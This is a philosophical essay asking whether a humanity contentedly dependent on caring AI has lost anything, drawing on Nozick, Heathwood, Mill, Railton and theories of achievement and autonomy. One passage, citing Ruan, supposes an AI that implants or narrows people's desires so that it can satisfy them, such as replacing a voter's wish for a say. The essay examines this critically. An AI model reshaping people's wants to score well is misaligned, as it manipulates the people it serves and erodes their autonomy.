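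Suppose an invented scale from 0 to 100 measures how much of the world's important work and decision-making people do for themselves. Today is at 60 and contented dependence is close to 0. Under the reversal test, a critic of contented dependence must also say what she thinks of 90, where people repair their own machines, grow more of their own food and sit on many more committees. She passes if she would welcome that. She can also pass if she thinks it would be worse than today, because she might think that the ideal is 40, with AI doing a good deal more than it does now, and that 0 is worse than 60. The test counts only against someone who thinks any move from 60 would be a mistake. Bostrom and Ord note that it gives a less definite verdict on very large changes, and Clarke (2016) argues that its useful range is even narrower than they recognise.

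They also propose a stronger version, the Double Reversal Test. Suppose a blight makes farming much more laborious, and AI systems take over the extra work, so people do as much as before. When the blight disappears years later, the systems keep running, so people do less farming than they ever did. Few of us would switch the systems off to get the work back. By Bostrom and Ord's reasoning, we should therefore have welcomed the systems even if there had been no blight.

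One can repeat the story with medicine, then the courts, then government, each time with a crisis and an AI that takes on the extra work. At some point many people would want to switch the systems off once the crisis was over. Someone who wants to take back government but not the weeding thinks that some work is worth doing ourselves, and isn't just clinging to what she is used to. She has to explain what makes that work worth doing.

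We can also reverse the choice, as De Brigard did. Suppose an AI offers to teach people born into contented dependence everything their ancestors knew, and to withdraw gradually as they learn. Their generation would spend decades studying hard, and their grandchildren would run the world.

If most people who depended on AI declined an offer of self-government, a hedonist might say that they were the best judges of their own lives. But status quo bias would lead them to decline whether or not self-government was better. Californians with poor electricity service were mostly happy to keep it, and nobody concludes that poor service is as good as reliable service. The decades of study needed for self-government would also lead people who depended on AI to decline, and they would know self-government only from stories. If we counted their refusal as proof that dependence is harmless, we would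 have to count our own refusal to enter it as proof that it is harmful.

If most of them accepted, we would learn more, because they would be choosing against both the bias and the burden. They would have shown that they wanted something they lacked, so a desire theorist could no longer say that their desires were fulfilled. A hedonist could still say that they had expected to enjoy self-government more, or had been curious. By the same reasoning, the reactions of people today who would gladly hand everything over to a caring AI are better evidence than the reactions of those who recoil, since the first group is choosing against what it knows.

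A fairer experiment would copy Rowland's. Participants would read about a man who has spent half his life among people who govern themselves and half in an AI's care, equally content in both, and choose which he should have from now on. None of the surveys above included this question. I expect most people would choose self-government, but the freebie problem would return, since they could choose it without giving up any of his contentment.

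### Contact with reality is not control over it

The experience machine takes away real companions, true beliefs and any effect on the world, all at once. Contented people who depend on AI keep their friends and surroundings, know that machines look after them, and still do many things that make a difference to one another.

Most of Nozick's complaints don't apply to contented people who depend on AI. There is an answer to whether a dependent woman is kind or witty, because her neighbours can tell. She is in touch with rivers, weather and other people, none of which an AI invented. When he discussed the shared illusion, Nozick wrote that we want actuality and want to share it, and she has both.

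Even if the experience machine argument succeeds, it doesn't show that a contented humanity has lost anything. Suppose the experiments had entirely supported Nozick and simple hedonism were false. A welfarist could adopt what Feldman calls truth-adjusted hedonism, on which it matters whether the things people take pleasure in are true. The man on his porch is glad that his children are safe, and they are, so his contentment would count in full and there would still be no loss. To show a loss, a critic needs evidence that people value doing and deciding things, and do so independently of how much they value true beliefs and real friends.

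The experiments offer hardly any evidence on whether people value agency itself. The closest comes from an accidental difference in wording between two surveys. In 2011, Weijers told people choosing for Boris that users of the machine still made autonomous decisions, and 60% of 124 favoured the machine. In the later survey he said that it only felt as though they did, and 55% favoured it. A defender of agency would predict a drop, but this one is far too small to mean anything with groups of that size.

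In a passage that readers quote less often, Nozick imagined further machines that would supply what the experience machine left out. A transformation machine would turn a person into the sort of person she wanted to be. A result machine would bring about in the real world any result that she would have produced. The novel would exist and the disease would be cured, and nobody need be deceived about either. An AI that does humanity's science and runs its courts is very like a result machine, except that it also achieves things people could never have managed.

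Nozick found "their living of our lives for us" the most disturbing thing about all these machines. He wrote that perhaps we want to live our lives ourselves, in contact with reality, but he did not argue for this. No one in these surveys had to choose whether to use a result machine.

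## Is it enough that people get what they want?

A desire theorist has good reason to welcome Nozick's result machine, or an AI that works like one, because it would really bring about what people want. But desires change, and a sufficiently capable AI could change them, which is a problem for the theory.

### Counting whatever people want

In the survey *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, Heathwood reports that many people find it hard to believe we can benefit someone by giving her things that will never interest her. The case for desire theories begins with this thought. If self-government will never interest people who are content to depend on AI, it is hard to see what good it would do them.

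The simplest desire theory of well-being counts whatever people actually want. As Heathwood's *The Problem of Defective Desires* (2005) formulates it, only basic desires count, meaning desires for something for its own sake. A man who turns on his CD player to hear a band gains nothing from the machine working unless he hears the band. The value of his life is the total intensity of his satisfied basic desires minus the total intensity of his frustrated ones. He must also still want the thing when he gets it, so fame does him no good if it comes after he has stopped wanting it.

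Suppose a woman votes in a city where votes change nothing. On an invented scale, she wants to live near her friends with intensity 8, to keep a good garden with intensity 4, and to have a say in how the city is run with intensity 6. She has the friends and the garden but no say, so a theory that adds satisfied desires and subtracts frustrated ones gives her a total of 8 + 4 − 6 = 6. If she stops wanting a say, her total rises to 12, although nothing around her has changed. If she still wanted a say and had one, it would be 18. She could also reach 18 by losing interest in politics and taking up singing, if she came to want to sing with intensity 6. On this theory, having a say is worth no more to her than any other satisfied desire of the same strength.

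Heathwood says that a man who will never be able to afford concerts is probably better off keeping his taste for Muzak than acquiring one for Mozart. By the same reasoning, people who will never regain control of their world are better off not wanting to.

The standard objection is that people can want things that are bad for them, like a thirsty man who drinks from a polluted river. Heathwood replies that quenching his thirst is good in itself but bad overall, because the illness frustrates so many of his later desires. A generation that gave up its skills for an easy life might be making the same mistake if the AI later failed. In contented dependence the AI never fails, so on Heathwood's theory nothing is wrong with the choice.

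Pointless desires are a harder case for the desire theory. John Rawls imagined a talented man whose one aim in life is to count the blades of grass on lawns. Heathwood accepts that this man is well off as long as he gets to count them. He says we are dismayed because we also judge lives by excellence and achievement, and a life can be poor in those respects while its welfare is high. A welfarist cannot use this reply, because it defends the desire theory (step 2 of the welfarist case) by giving up the claim that only well-being matters (step 1). Heathwood even suggests that the value of an outcome may depend on whether people's welfare comes from something pointless. Anyone who agrees could say that contented people are doing very well but that their world is still worse than it might have been.

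### Counting what an informed person would want

Many desire theorists deal with the polluted river differently, by counting only informed desires. The man would not want the water if he knew what was in it. *Against utilitarianism*, a forum post, describes Richard Brandt's 1979 theory as measuring utility by how far the desires of a person's fully informed self are satisfied. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, spells out how much "fully" can require. The person would have to know about every life open to her, be able to understand what she knew, have experienced all those lives, and make no mistakes about how to get what she wanted.

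James Griffin objected that giving people what their informed selves would want may not benefit them. He might want caviar if he fully appreciated it, but giving it to him now, before he has acquired the taste, would do him no good. Shemmer gives the example of an uneducated labourer whose informed self loves proving theorems. Similarly, an educated version of a girl born into contented dependence might long to run the power grid, but it wouldn't follow that putting the girl in charge of it would benefit her.

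Peter Railton therefore asked what the informed self would want for the uninformed one. On the definition Shemmer quotes, a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he considered his present situation "fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances" and made no errors of reasoning. The girl's informed self, as her adviser, might recommend an education followed by the power grid, or tell her to enjoy her garden.

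It is unclear how the adviser should decide. Heathwood points out in a survey that the adviser might despise the girl's ignorance and wish her ill. If we stipulate that the adviser wants what is good for the girl, the definition becomes circular. Shemmer finds the same circularity in the suggestion that the adviser should leave out whatever the girl wouldn't enjoy, since that relies on an idea of pleasure and well-being that the theory was supposed to supply. An adviser who loves governing herself would have to know how much weight to give the girl's present contentment, and Railton's definition doesn't specify this.

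According to Shemmer, Griffin thought it reasonable to desire only what is already good. If so, informed people would want self-government because it is good, and a critic could ask what makes it good apart from anyone's wanting it. David Enoch, whom *Against utilitarianism* quotes, pushes desire theorists towards the same question. We check a watch's batteries because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, there would be no reason to check. Similarly, if wanting things makes them good, it is odd to insist on improving people's wants before counting them. Someone who discounts contented people's desires because those people know too little seems to think that they can be wrong about what is good.

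### Can one person know both lives?

An adviser who has experienced every life open to a person may be impossible. Rosati (1995) describes theories like Railton's as attempts to lift us out of our limited perspectives into an "unlimited bird's-eye perspective". One of her objections, according to Norlin's (1995) review of her paper, is that a person may not care what the adviser wants. The adviser needs empathy to understand how a tactless woman hurts her friends, but if the woman has none, she may not care about the adviser's wishes. Contented people might likewise not care about a passionate democrat's advice.

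Rosati's other objection is that no single character could appreciate very different lives. The same person can choose between two flavours of ice cream, but only a certain sort of person can fully appreciate a life of close attention to others, and a different sort is at home in a life of cheerful obtuseness. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no settled personality with which to prefer either. Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, also concludes that the approach is unworkable. *Against utilitarianism* outlines his dilemma as follows. If the adviser lives the lives one after another and remembers them, the earlier lives will have changed her by the time she starts each new one. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she has a series of verdicts that may conflict and no agreed way of combining them.

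Both objections apply to contented dependence. Suppose the adviser spends forty years running a hospital and then forty years being looked after. She will probably be restless in the second life, or exhausted and grateful, and she can't learn from either reaction how that life feels to someone who has never run anything.

These objections do not show that comparing lives is hopeless. Norlin says that Rosati raises difficulties without proving that the adviser is impossible. Stephen Campbell, whose thesis the forum post discusses, thinks a rough ranking would be enough, since we manage with rough comparisons in ordinary life. Norlin also suggests weakening the condition, so that an informed person knows everything she is capable of knowing. This removes the need for an adviser who has lived a thousand lives, but it creates a problem when a whole population has lost abilities.

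### Asking contented people

To apply an informed-desire theory to contented dependence, we have to decide whose desires count. The generation that hands over control knows self-government well but dependence only from forecasts. Its great-grandchildren will know self-government only from history. People who live through the change will know both, as John Stuart Mill thought competent judges of pleasures should, but they will judge dependence by tastes they formed before it. On any desire theory, a person's good depends on her own desires. A founding generation's well-informed choice of dependence would therefore help to show that it was good for them, but couldn't show that it was good for someone born a century later.

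We then have to say what a woman born into dependence would need to know. This would include what people used to do for themselves and what they got out of it, whether they could have used AI without losing those abilities, and how she came to have her tastes. *On the limits of idealized values* lists several things that such theories might require, including all the relevant information, a vivid imaginative acquaintance with it, and a long process of reflection and argument. These requirements could give different answers. She might read a history of parliaments and not care, then change her mind after a year of arguing about it with her friends.

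She would also have to learn nearly all of this from the AI, since no human could check it. The AI's care is assumed to be reliable, but a kind provider might still leave out whatever would make her unhappy. If it did, her desires would be uninformed, however well it satisfied them.

People who can no longer judge such things may still have informed desires, depending on the kind of test. Railton's test is hypothetical, so people can have informed desires even if they cannot judge. A toddler who hates injections, for example, would want the vaccine if she understood it. But the more understanding we have to add, the less the adviser resembles the person she is advising, and the stronger Griffin's and Rosati's objections become.

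Norlin's weaker condition looks better suited to real people, but "capable of knowing" has two readings. If it means what the woman could grasp today, then the more a population forgets how to think about politics, the more easily it passes. If it means what she could grasp after a good education, the test concerns an educated woman again. The second reading is better, because ignorance shouldn't make a test of information easier to pass. On that reading, people's present contentment doesn't settle whether they have what they would want, because nobody knows whether they would want their independence back after ten years at school.

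### Sour grapes

Jon Elster made the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour a standard example of an adaptive preference, one that has shrunk or shifted to fit what is available. Amartya Sen worried that people in lasting poverty or subjection can come to want very little and so may report that they are satisfied. A theorist who considered only whether their desires were satisfied would have to say that their lives were going well. Heathwood grants in his survey that the desire theory may be unable to explain why it is unfortunate for someone to get everything he wants because he has stopped wanting the rest.

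The first people to lose control of their world might decide afterwards that governing had never been worth the trouble, like the fox who calls the grapes sour once he can't reach them. Their descendants would never have wanted control in the first place. Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* covers both cases, because it includes preferences that people form in response to their options as well as those they change. Bruckner argues that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth pursuing. A runner with bad knees might take up swimming and come to like it better, and nobody thinks that swimming does her less good because she would never have tried it with healthy knees. For Bruckner, whether an adaptive preference is worth pursuing depends on the person's own appraisal of it.

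Most contented people would presumably endorse their preferences if asked, but so might some of the people Sen had in mind, if the appraisal were quick. If the appraisal required thorough knowledge of the alternatives, we would face the earlier problem of the adviser who has lived too many lives.

Some philosophers argue that adaptation never makes a preference objectionable. Sen's cases trouble us because the people in them are hungry, ill or under someone else's power, and we can see that this is bad for them without knowing where their preferences came from. People who contentedly depend on AI have food, medicine and friends but lack skill and control. A critic who calls this a deprivation has to explain why skill and control are good for people who don't want them. An objective list theorist can answer that some things are good for people whether or not they want them, but a desire theorist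 cannot.

Adaptation weakens people's preferences as evidence of what is good for them, as status quo bias does. If a runner who can no longer run comes to like swimming, that shows only that swimming suits her better than the other things she can still do.

### Desires that the AI put there

AI can change what people want without waiting for them to adapt. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) points out that AI systems can persuade people and alter their options while also responding to their choices. A system could therefore become very effective at "satisfying wants it helps to induce, intensify, or narrow". The paper is conceptual and does not measure how far this happens. Ruan argues that people's choices would then be a poor guide to their welfare, and proposes judging AI and other institutions by what they add to people's lasting capabilities to flourish,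 a standard that abandons the desire theory instead of repairing it.

The voter's example shows how such a system could score well under the theory. The AI can raise her total from 6 to 18 by giving her a say, or to 12 by removing her wish for one. It can also replace that wish with a new one of intensity 20, say to live under a blue ceiling. It could then easily paint her ceiling blue, which would bring her total to 32. If the AI's task is to satisfy people's desires as much as possible, this is the best of the three options.

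Derek Parfit makes a similar objection. He imagines offering to inject someone with an addictive drug, so that she will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, and promising her an ample supply. If well-being is the sum of satisfied desires, she should accept, but Parfit thinks few people would. His answer was to count only desires about one's life as a whole or a large part of it, but many people may have no such desires. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant To Well-being?*, proposes that a desire counts only if the person is genuinely attracted to the thing, not merely disposed to pursue it. This excludes the addict's desire, since she may feel driven to the drug without finding it appealing. It doesn't deal with the ceiling example if the AI does its work well, because the woman will love seeing the ceiling every morning.

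Desire theorists also disagree about whether we benefit a person by giving her a new desire and satisfying it, or only by satisfying desires she already has. If only existing desires matter, the AI does nothing for the woman by implanting a wish for blue ceilings, but satisfying the wish once she has it does benefit her. A child born into dependence has no earlier desires to appeal to, since all of hers form in a world the AI runs.

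In his 2005 paper, Heathwood considers a man who wants a haircutting gadget only because he watched too many late-night infomercials. If he has lost interest by the time it arrives, it does him no good, because he benefits only if he wants it while he has it. If he is still pleased with it, Heathwood says it does benefit him, wherever the desire came from. Heathwood can make sense of an "inauthentic" desire only as one that conflicts with many of the person's other desires. That account fits the desire for the gadget, which is one odd wish among many older ones. But an AI that had shaped all of someone's desires since childhood could leave no such conflict, and Heathwood would have to call her desires as authentic as anyone's. He could add that parents and schools also shape children's desires without asking them.

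Sumner is stricter, requiring that a person's satisfaction with her life be informed and autonomous, so that it reflects her own view rather than ignorance or manipulation. Parents who raise a daughter to love music usually leave her able to lose interest in it. If the AI told people how it had influenced their tastes and left them able to reconsider, their contentment could meet Sumner's requirement. If it had trained them out of asking such questions, their contentment would not be good evidence that their lives were going well, even if they enjoyed every day. Sumner treats autonomy as a condition on satisfaction, which is a weaker claim than that autonomy is good in itself.

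So satisfying a desire that the provider implanted probably does benefit the person, if she is really attracted to the thing. Heathwood's theory implies that the AI did her no harm by removing her wish for a say, because a wish she no longer has can't be frustrated. This is harder to accept. To call the removal a loss, a desire theorist would have to count desires that people no longer have.

### Desires about humanity's future

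Many people alive today want humanity to keep governing itself, or to work out the laws of physics, or to settle other planets by its own efforts. Bostrom (2012) notes in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* that an existential catastrophe would frustrate many strong preferences. Contented dependence would frustrate some of the same ones, whether or not it counts as a catastrophe. If a frustrated desire is bad for the person who had it, contented dependence could be bad for people alive today even if it began after they had died and all their descendants were happy.

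A story of Parfit's makes it hard to believe that our lives go better whenever we get what we want. He meets a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and strongly wants him to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit ever hearing of it. It seems wrong to say that the recovery makes Parfit's life go better. Heathwood thinks this kind of case, rather than the problem of defective desires, is probably what refutes the theory he defended in 2005.

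Mark Overvold proposed counting only desires for things that can happen only while the person exists. This excludes anyone's hopes for humanity in the year 2300, but also the wish that one's football team will win, although a devoted fan surely gains something when it does. Heathwood's survey describes another solution, counting a desire only if its outcome affects the person's awareness or experience. The fan's wish then counts, because he sees the result, and hopes for the year 2300 still don't. But on that view, neither a spouse's secret affair nor a powerless vote harms someone who never finds out about it. The desire theorist then agrees with the hedonist about the deceived voter, a case where the desire theory had seemed to give the better answer.

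The desires of the dead raise a further problem. If a man has wanted for years to go skydiving on his fortieth birthday but hates the idea as the day approaches, he probably should not go. Yet we respect people's wishes about their burial. One explanation is that the man wanted to skydive only if he still felt like it, while a wish about one's burial carries no such condition. Someone who spent her life campaigning for democracy wanted it whether or not she would still care about it, so her desire is more like the wish about burial. Dale Dorsey has suggested that when such a desire comes true, the person benefits at the time she had it. R. M. Hare excluded all desires about what happens at a time other than when the person has them, including people's desires about what happens after they die.

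Suppose these desires do count, and each of the 8 billion people now living wants humanity to stay independent, with intensity 5. Contented dependence then scores minus 40 billion points and independence plus 40 billion, a difference of 80 billion. If people in the two futures were equally satisfied, independence would be better. But if independence left each descendant worse off by just a tenth of a point, the loss over a hundred generations of 10 billion people each would be 100 billion points, and dependence would be better. The desires of the living would still matter, but small differences in the lives of later people could outweigh them.

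The example also assumes that everyone alive today wants the same thing. Some would gladly hand everything over to a caring AI. Many care less about who is in charge than about whether their grandchildren will be happy, and a contented but dependent humanity would fulfil that wish. A desire theorist would have to add up all these wishes, and no one knows what the total would be.

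## Are the pleasures of a passive life worth less?

Bentham and Sidgwick put every pleasure on one scale, so for them enough time in a warm bath can be worth as much as an evening of Haydn. John Stuart Mill was also a hedonist, but he thought that some kinds of pleasure are better than others, simply as pleasures, and that someone who has only the lesser kinds is missing out on happiness even if she is content. A welfarist who agrees with Mill can therefore argue that people who contentedly depend on AI have lost something, without appealing to any value besides happiness.

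### Socrates and the fool

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill was answering critics who called hedonism a doctrine fit for pigs. Earlier utilitarians had replied that the pleasures of the mind last longer, cost less and are safer than those of the body. Mill agreed, but that reply does not show that poetry is better in itself. Saunders (2010), in *J. S. Mill's Conception of Utility*, points out that these advantages would give a man no reason to prefer poetry to pushpin, a children's game, on the night before his execution, if both gave him the same amount of pleasure. Mill wanted to say that the poetry would be better even then.

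Mill proposed a test for comparing two pleasures. If all or almost all of the people who have experienced both and can enjoy them clearly prefer one, and not because they feel morally obliged to, that one is more desirable. If they prefer it even though it brings more discontent, and would not give it up for any amount of the other that they are capable of enjoying, it is higher in quality, by so much that quantity hardly matters.

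Mill thought it unquestionable that people who know both kinds of pleasure prefer a way of life that uses their higher faculties, by which he meant the intellect, the feelings and imagination, and the moral sentiments. He wrote that no intelligent person would agree to become a fool, even if she believed the fool was more satisfied with his lot than she was with hers. He held that it is "better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied" and that a fool who disagrees knows only his own side of the question.

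Mill replies that people who think the dissatisfied Socrates gives up happiness are confusing happiness with contentment, because a creature with little capacity for enjoyment is easy to satisfy. He also says that many people with plenty of tranquillity can be content with very little pleasure. So he would not accept people's contentment as evidence that they were as happy as their ancestors.

Mill's view also leads to a different conclusion about Nagel's brain-injured man. Even if the man's days are as pleasant as before, Mill can say the injury harmed him badly, since nobody who knew both lives would choose the infant's life.

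Mill's explanation of the preference helps his case less. He attributes it mainly to a sense of dignity, and allows that pride and the love of personal independence play a part. But if someone refuses out of pride to become a fool, her refusal doesn't show that the fool's pleasures are worse as pleasures, since she may just care more about something else.

### Is a better pleasure just more pleasure?

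Sidgwick argued that anyone who wants only pleasure must always prefer the more pleasant experience to the less pleasant one. When people say that the pleasures of mutual affection are higher in quality than those of appetite, they often mean only that affection is more pleasant. If they mean anything else, they are aiming at something besides pleasure. Under his own definition of pleasure, as a feeling we take to be desirable, it even seems "a contradiction in terms" to call the less pleasant feeling preferable.

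Moore, who rejected hedonism, agreed that one must choose between hedonism and a test of quality, and credited Sidgwick with seeing this. F. H. Bradley, whom Saunders quotes, said that nobody can weigh a little of a higher pleasure against a lot of a lower one without a common measure, which he thought could only be quantity.

If a "higher" pleasure is only a more pleasant one, a passive life that is pleasant enough must be as good as any other, and Mill has added nothing to Bentham. If "higher" means something like "nobler", then nobility is good for people as well as pleasure, and hedonism is false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Stuart Mill* notes that Mill would then not be a utilitarian by his own definition, which requires hedonism. This is more a problem for Mill than a defence of the welfarist case, because someone who thinks noble pleasures are better for the people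 who have them can still be a welfarist and reject only step 2 of the case.

Crisp (1997), in the *Routledge Philosophy Guidebook to Mill on Utilitarianism*, thinks the dilemma begs the question because it assumes that how pleasurable an experience is depends only on its intensity and duration. Mill holds that the kind of experience matters too. If asked why, he can answer that it just does, and Bentham would have to say the same about intensity.

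Mill holds that a noble experience nobody enjoys is worthless. Crisp still asks why, if nobility can make an enjoyed experience better, it can't be good by itself. In 1997 he took this as a reason to abandon hedonism, though he later returned to it. Mill could reply that nobility is like salt, which improves a stew but isn't good alone. That concedes, however, that enjoyment isn't the only thing that makes the experience good.

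Saunders compares Mill's hedonist to a drinker who cares only about wine. She prefers more wine to less, yet she may choose a glass of excellent wine over a bottle of poor wine, and nobody concludes from this that she cares about something other than wine. This is a fair answer to Bradley, because the drinker trades quality against quantity without reducing one to the other. It is a weaker answer to Sidgwick, who could say that she cares about flavour and drinks wine to get it.

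Feldman's attitudinal hedonism gives Mill's idea a more exact form. One version of the theory adjusts the value of each pleasure for the "altitude" of its object, meaning how worthy the object is of being enjoyed. Suppose, on the invented scale used earlier, that over 80 years a woman who helps to run her world averages +3 and a man in contented dependence averages +4. By quantity alone, his total is higher, 320 to 240. If half of her pleasure is in higher things and counts double, while all of his counts once, her total rises to 360 and exceeds his. If the higher half counted only one and a half times, her total would be 300 and his would still be higher, so the result depends on a weighting that nobody knows how to measure.

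### Can any amount of comfort make up for a higher pleasure?

Riley avoids the need for a weighting by holding that a higher pleasure outranks any amount of a lower one. In *Is Qualitative Hedonism Incoherent?*, he argues against critics in the tradition of Bradley and Moore that this ranking relies on no standard other than pleasure. Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz thought that one pleasure could be superior in Mill's sense without being infinitely superior. Riley replies in *Millian Qualitative Superiorities and Utilitarianism, Part I* (2008) that for a hedonist the superiority must be infinite. In effect, he treats a difference in quality as an infinite difference in quantity.

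Riley's reading implies that no length of life could make the oyster better off than Haydn, but also that one should never give up any higher pleasure for lower ones. Crisp imagines choosing between all of Jane Austen's novels and all but *Northanger Abbey* plus a huge variety of bodily pleasures. It seems quite rational to choose the second option. Crisp finds Mill's claim more plausible about whole lives than about single pleasures. He also asks why any one step should make an infinite difference if pleasures range from bodily to intellectual in small steps.

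Saunders (2011), in *Reinterpreting the Form of Qualitative Hedonism Advanced by J.S. Mill*, denies that a pleasure's quality can be reduced to any quantity, finite or infinite, and sees no reason why the higher pleasure should always be preferred to the lower. Mill's text supports this. He says only that some pleasures may be far superior to others, and he compares them with as much of the lower pleasure as a human being can enjoy, which is finite.

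On Riley's reading, people who contentedly depend on AI would be worse off than we are if they had even slightly fewer higher pleasures. But people with no jobs and excellent schools might easily have slightly more, and they would then be better off than we are, whatever else they had lost. It is hard to trust a result that such a small difference can reverse, so Saunders's looser reading seems better.

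### When nobody knows both lives

Mill's judges, who compare the quality of two pleasures, must be able to enjoy both for the right reasons. In Crisp's example, a man who likes Hegel only because the lecturer was beautiful is not a competent judge of philosophy. If people permanently lose their higher faculties, no competent judges will be left. But Crisp and Saunders both treat the judges' verdict as evidence, like a jury's. On that view, a pleasure's quality doesn't depend on having judges, and the verdict of earlier judges would still count.

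A surgeon who is 45 when AI takes over all operations might still be able to operate at 50 and miss it badly, yet say at 80 that she would not go back. Her granddaughter, who has never learned to do anything so difficult, might not see why anyone would want to operate. Mill would discount both the surgeon's opinion at 80 and her granddaughter's. He calls the capacity for nobler feelings "a very tender plant", which dies from "mere want of sustenance", and he thinks most young people lose it quickly if their work and company don't exercise it. People then settle for inferior pleasures because they can't get or enjoy any others. By this account a whole population could become passive without anyone choosing it, and its members could sincerely say that they missed nothing.

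That leaves the surgeon's opinion at 50, but she judges by tastes she formed in the operating theatre. Alan Ryan, quoted by Crisp, doubted that a philosopher who is a half-hearted sensualist can judge a life of debauchery, or that a sensualist flicking through Hume can judge philosophy. Crisp replies that many philosophers enjoy both philosophy and sensual pleasure, and that we know quite a lot about a pig's life because we also eat, sleep and play. Similarly, the surgeon has had holidays. But a holiday is a rest from work, and Mill himself says that repose and excitement each make us want the other, so a fortnight off is a poor guide to a life of leisure.

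Mill also makes his test too hard to fail. He doubts that anyone who stayed equally capable of both kinds of pleasure has ever calmly preferred the lower. When people do choose the lower, he says they are weak-willed or have already lost the capacity for anything better. These two explanations let him dismiss almost any judge who disagrees with him.

A fairer test would be to establish what people can enjoy before asking them what they prefer. Suppose we found 100 retired surgeons who can still operate and still love doing it, and offered them their old jobs back. If 70 preferred to stay retired, Mill would have to accept their verdict, because he says that where competent judges differ, the majority's judgement is final. Few such surgeons might remain after a decade, though psychologists would have to establish how fast disuse destroys abilities and interests.

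Mill's remark about the tender plant can also support the other side. He blamed people's jobs, and their lack of time and opportunity, for killing their higher tastes. Contented dependence on AI removes those jobs and gives people time. Someone who now spends ten hours a day packing boxes might take up history or astronomy for the first time. Mill thought that a decent education could give everyone in a civilised country a cultivated mind, and people who depend on AI could still have that education. His argument therefore counts against a humanity that has stopped using its mind, but humanity could depend on AI without doing so.

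### Listening without composing

Suppose that AI writes string quartets as good as Haydn's and that people listen to them closely. They notice when a theme returns in a different key, and they argue in the interval about whether the slow movement is too long. None of them can compose, but by Mill's description they are still using their higher faculties. He says that a cultivated mind, which need not be a philosopher's, finds endless interest in nature, art, poetry and history. It can contemplate all of these without making them. When Mill was depressed as a young man, crying over a passage in the writer Marmontel's memoirs and reading Wordsworth helped him recover.

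Who wrote a work may sometimes matter. The passage in Marmontel's memoirs was about his father's death, and Mill might have felt less if he had learned that neither man had existed. But contented people still have Marmontel, Wordsworth and Haydn, so the AI's quartets add to what they can enjoy.

Mill's point is stronger for making things than for enjoying them. He describes a happy life as having "a decided predominance of the active over the passive", and Saunders connects his view with what John Rawls called the Aristotelian Principle, that people enjoy using their abilities, and enjoy it more the more developed or complex the ability is. Composing a quartet usually takes more musical ability than hearing one. But following a difficult quartet may take more than picking out a tune with one finger, and Saunders counts reading a book or watching television as an activity. On this principle,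 an attentive audience loses some pleasure by never composing, though perhaps not much.

Mill writes that anyone who takes even a small part in the struggle against poverty and disease enjoys the struggle itself, and would not give up that enjoyment for any selfish indulgence. People living in contented dependence cannot have this pleasure, because the AI has finished that work. But Mill hoped that people would one day finish most of it themselves, and their descendants would then have lacked this pleasure too.

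To show that the audience has lost more than this, a follower of Mill would need judges who both compose and listen, and who would give up listening first. Such people exist now, and many composers would no doubt say that they could never stop composing. Some would add that they would go on even if they enjoyed listening more. Those composers are no longer judging which pleasure is better, because they think that writing a quartet is worth doing whether or not they enjoy it more than listening.

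## Do achievement and autonomy have value that contentment cannot replace?

A composer who would go on writing quartets even if she enjoyed listening more treats a quartet as an achievement. Objective list theorists often count achievement and autonomy as good for a person in themselves. According to *The Elements of Well-Being*, such a theory implies that a life full of pleasure and other satisfied desires could still be of low quality because it lacked these goods. If such a theory is true, step 2 of the welfarist case would be false.

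### What makes something an achievement

Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, summarises the theory of her book *Achievement*, on which an achievement is a difficult and competent process that ends in a product. The product can be worthless. Standing on top of Everest does nobody any good, yet Hillary and Norgay's climb was a great achievement, and a helicopter ride to the same spot would not have been. Difficulty depends on the person, so tying his shoelaces is an achievement for a man with one arm. The competence requirement excludes people who have no idea what they are doing, but it allows for luck, as in the development of penicillin.

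It seems strange that difficulty should be good, since we mostly try to avoid it. Bradford gives a perfectionist explanation, arguing that the will is one of the human capacities whose use is good for us, and that we use it extensively when we do something hard.

Thomas Hurka explains the value of difficulty differently in his half of Hurka and Tasioulas's *Games and the Good* (2006). In his deliberately artificial model, each goal a person reaches without relying on luck is worth one unit, plus one more for every other goal she reached as a means to it. Suppose a woman wants to open a restaurant. She needs a menu and a staff, and each of those requires reaching two smaller goals. The four smaller goals are worth 1 each, the menu and the staff 3 each, and the restaurant 7, for a total of 17. Seven unrelated goals would be worth 7 in total. If a flood stops the restaurant from opening, her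 total is 10.

Hurka thinks of achievement as the practical counterpart of knowledge. When a person knows something, her mind fits the world, and when she achieves something, she makes the world fit her mind. Someone in the experience machine has neither knowledge nor achievement. Hurka also holds that an activity is better in itself when it brings about something good, so we should admire Garry Kasparov less than Nelson Mandela even if chess is as hard as politics.

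### When machines do the work

Some philosophers of work describe an "achievement gap" when machines take over people's tasks and leave them little to take credit for. How great an achievement is depends on the value of the result, how much the person contributed to it other than by luck, and how much effort or sacrifice it took. It may also matter whether the person took on the task freely. Automation tends to reduce the first three. A warehouse worker who follows a route planned by an algorithm contributes less than one who plans the route. Even the designers of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, can't take credit for its moves, since it developed its own strategy.

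Automation can also create better jobs, and the gap need not grow overall. But in contented dependence, AI can work without human help, so the gap extends to medicine, farming, law and science. People who depend on AI still raise families, which Bradford counts as an achievement, and they could spend years mastering the cello. They have mainly lost the chance to do difficult things that strangers need.

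### Being part author of one's life

Joseph Raz's ideal of autonomy concerns how a whole life comes about. Burra (2016), in *Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty*, quotes his description of an autonomous person as "part author of his own life". Raz thinks the ability to live this way is valuable only because living this way is valuable. Living this way requires certain mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and freedom from coercion and manipulation. He imagines two people who lack autonomy, a man in a pit who can make only trivial choices and a hunted woman who can think only of staying alive.

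In *Well-Being* (1986), James Griffin included autonomy among the things that make a life good, alongside liberty and the basic capabilities that enable people to act. He also listed accomplishment, and did so again in *‘Wellbeing’, ‘welfare’, ‘utility’ and ‘quality of life’* (1998).

Contented people have many more options than the man in the pit. They can choose their friends, spouses, towns and religions. Raz says a person's options should let her exercise the capacities humans have an innate drive to use, such as moving about, imagining things, feeling affection and occupying the mind. Contented people would easily pass this test. Steven Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, thinks the test is too easy, because the Old Order Amish also pass it and he does not believe their community offers its members enough choice.

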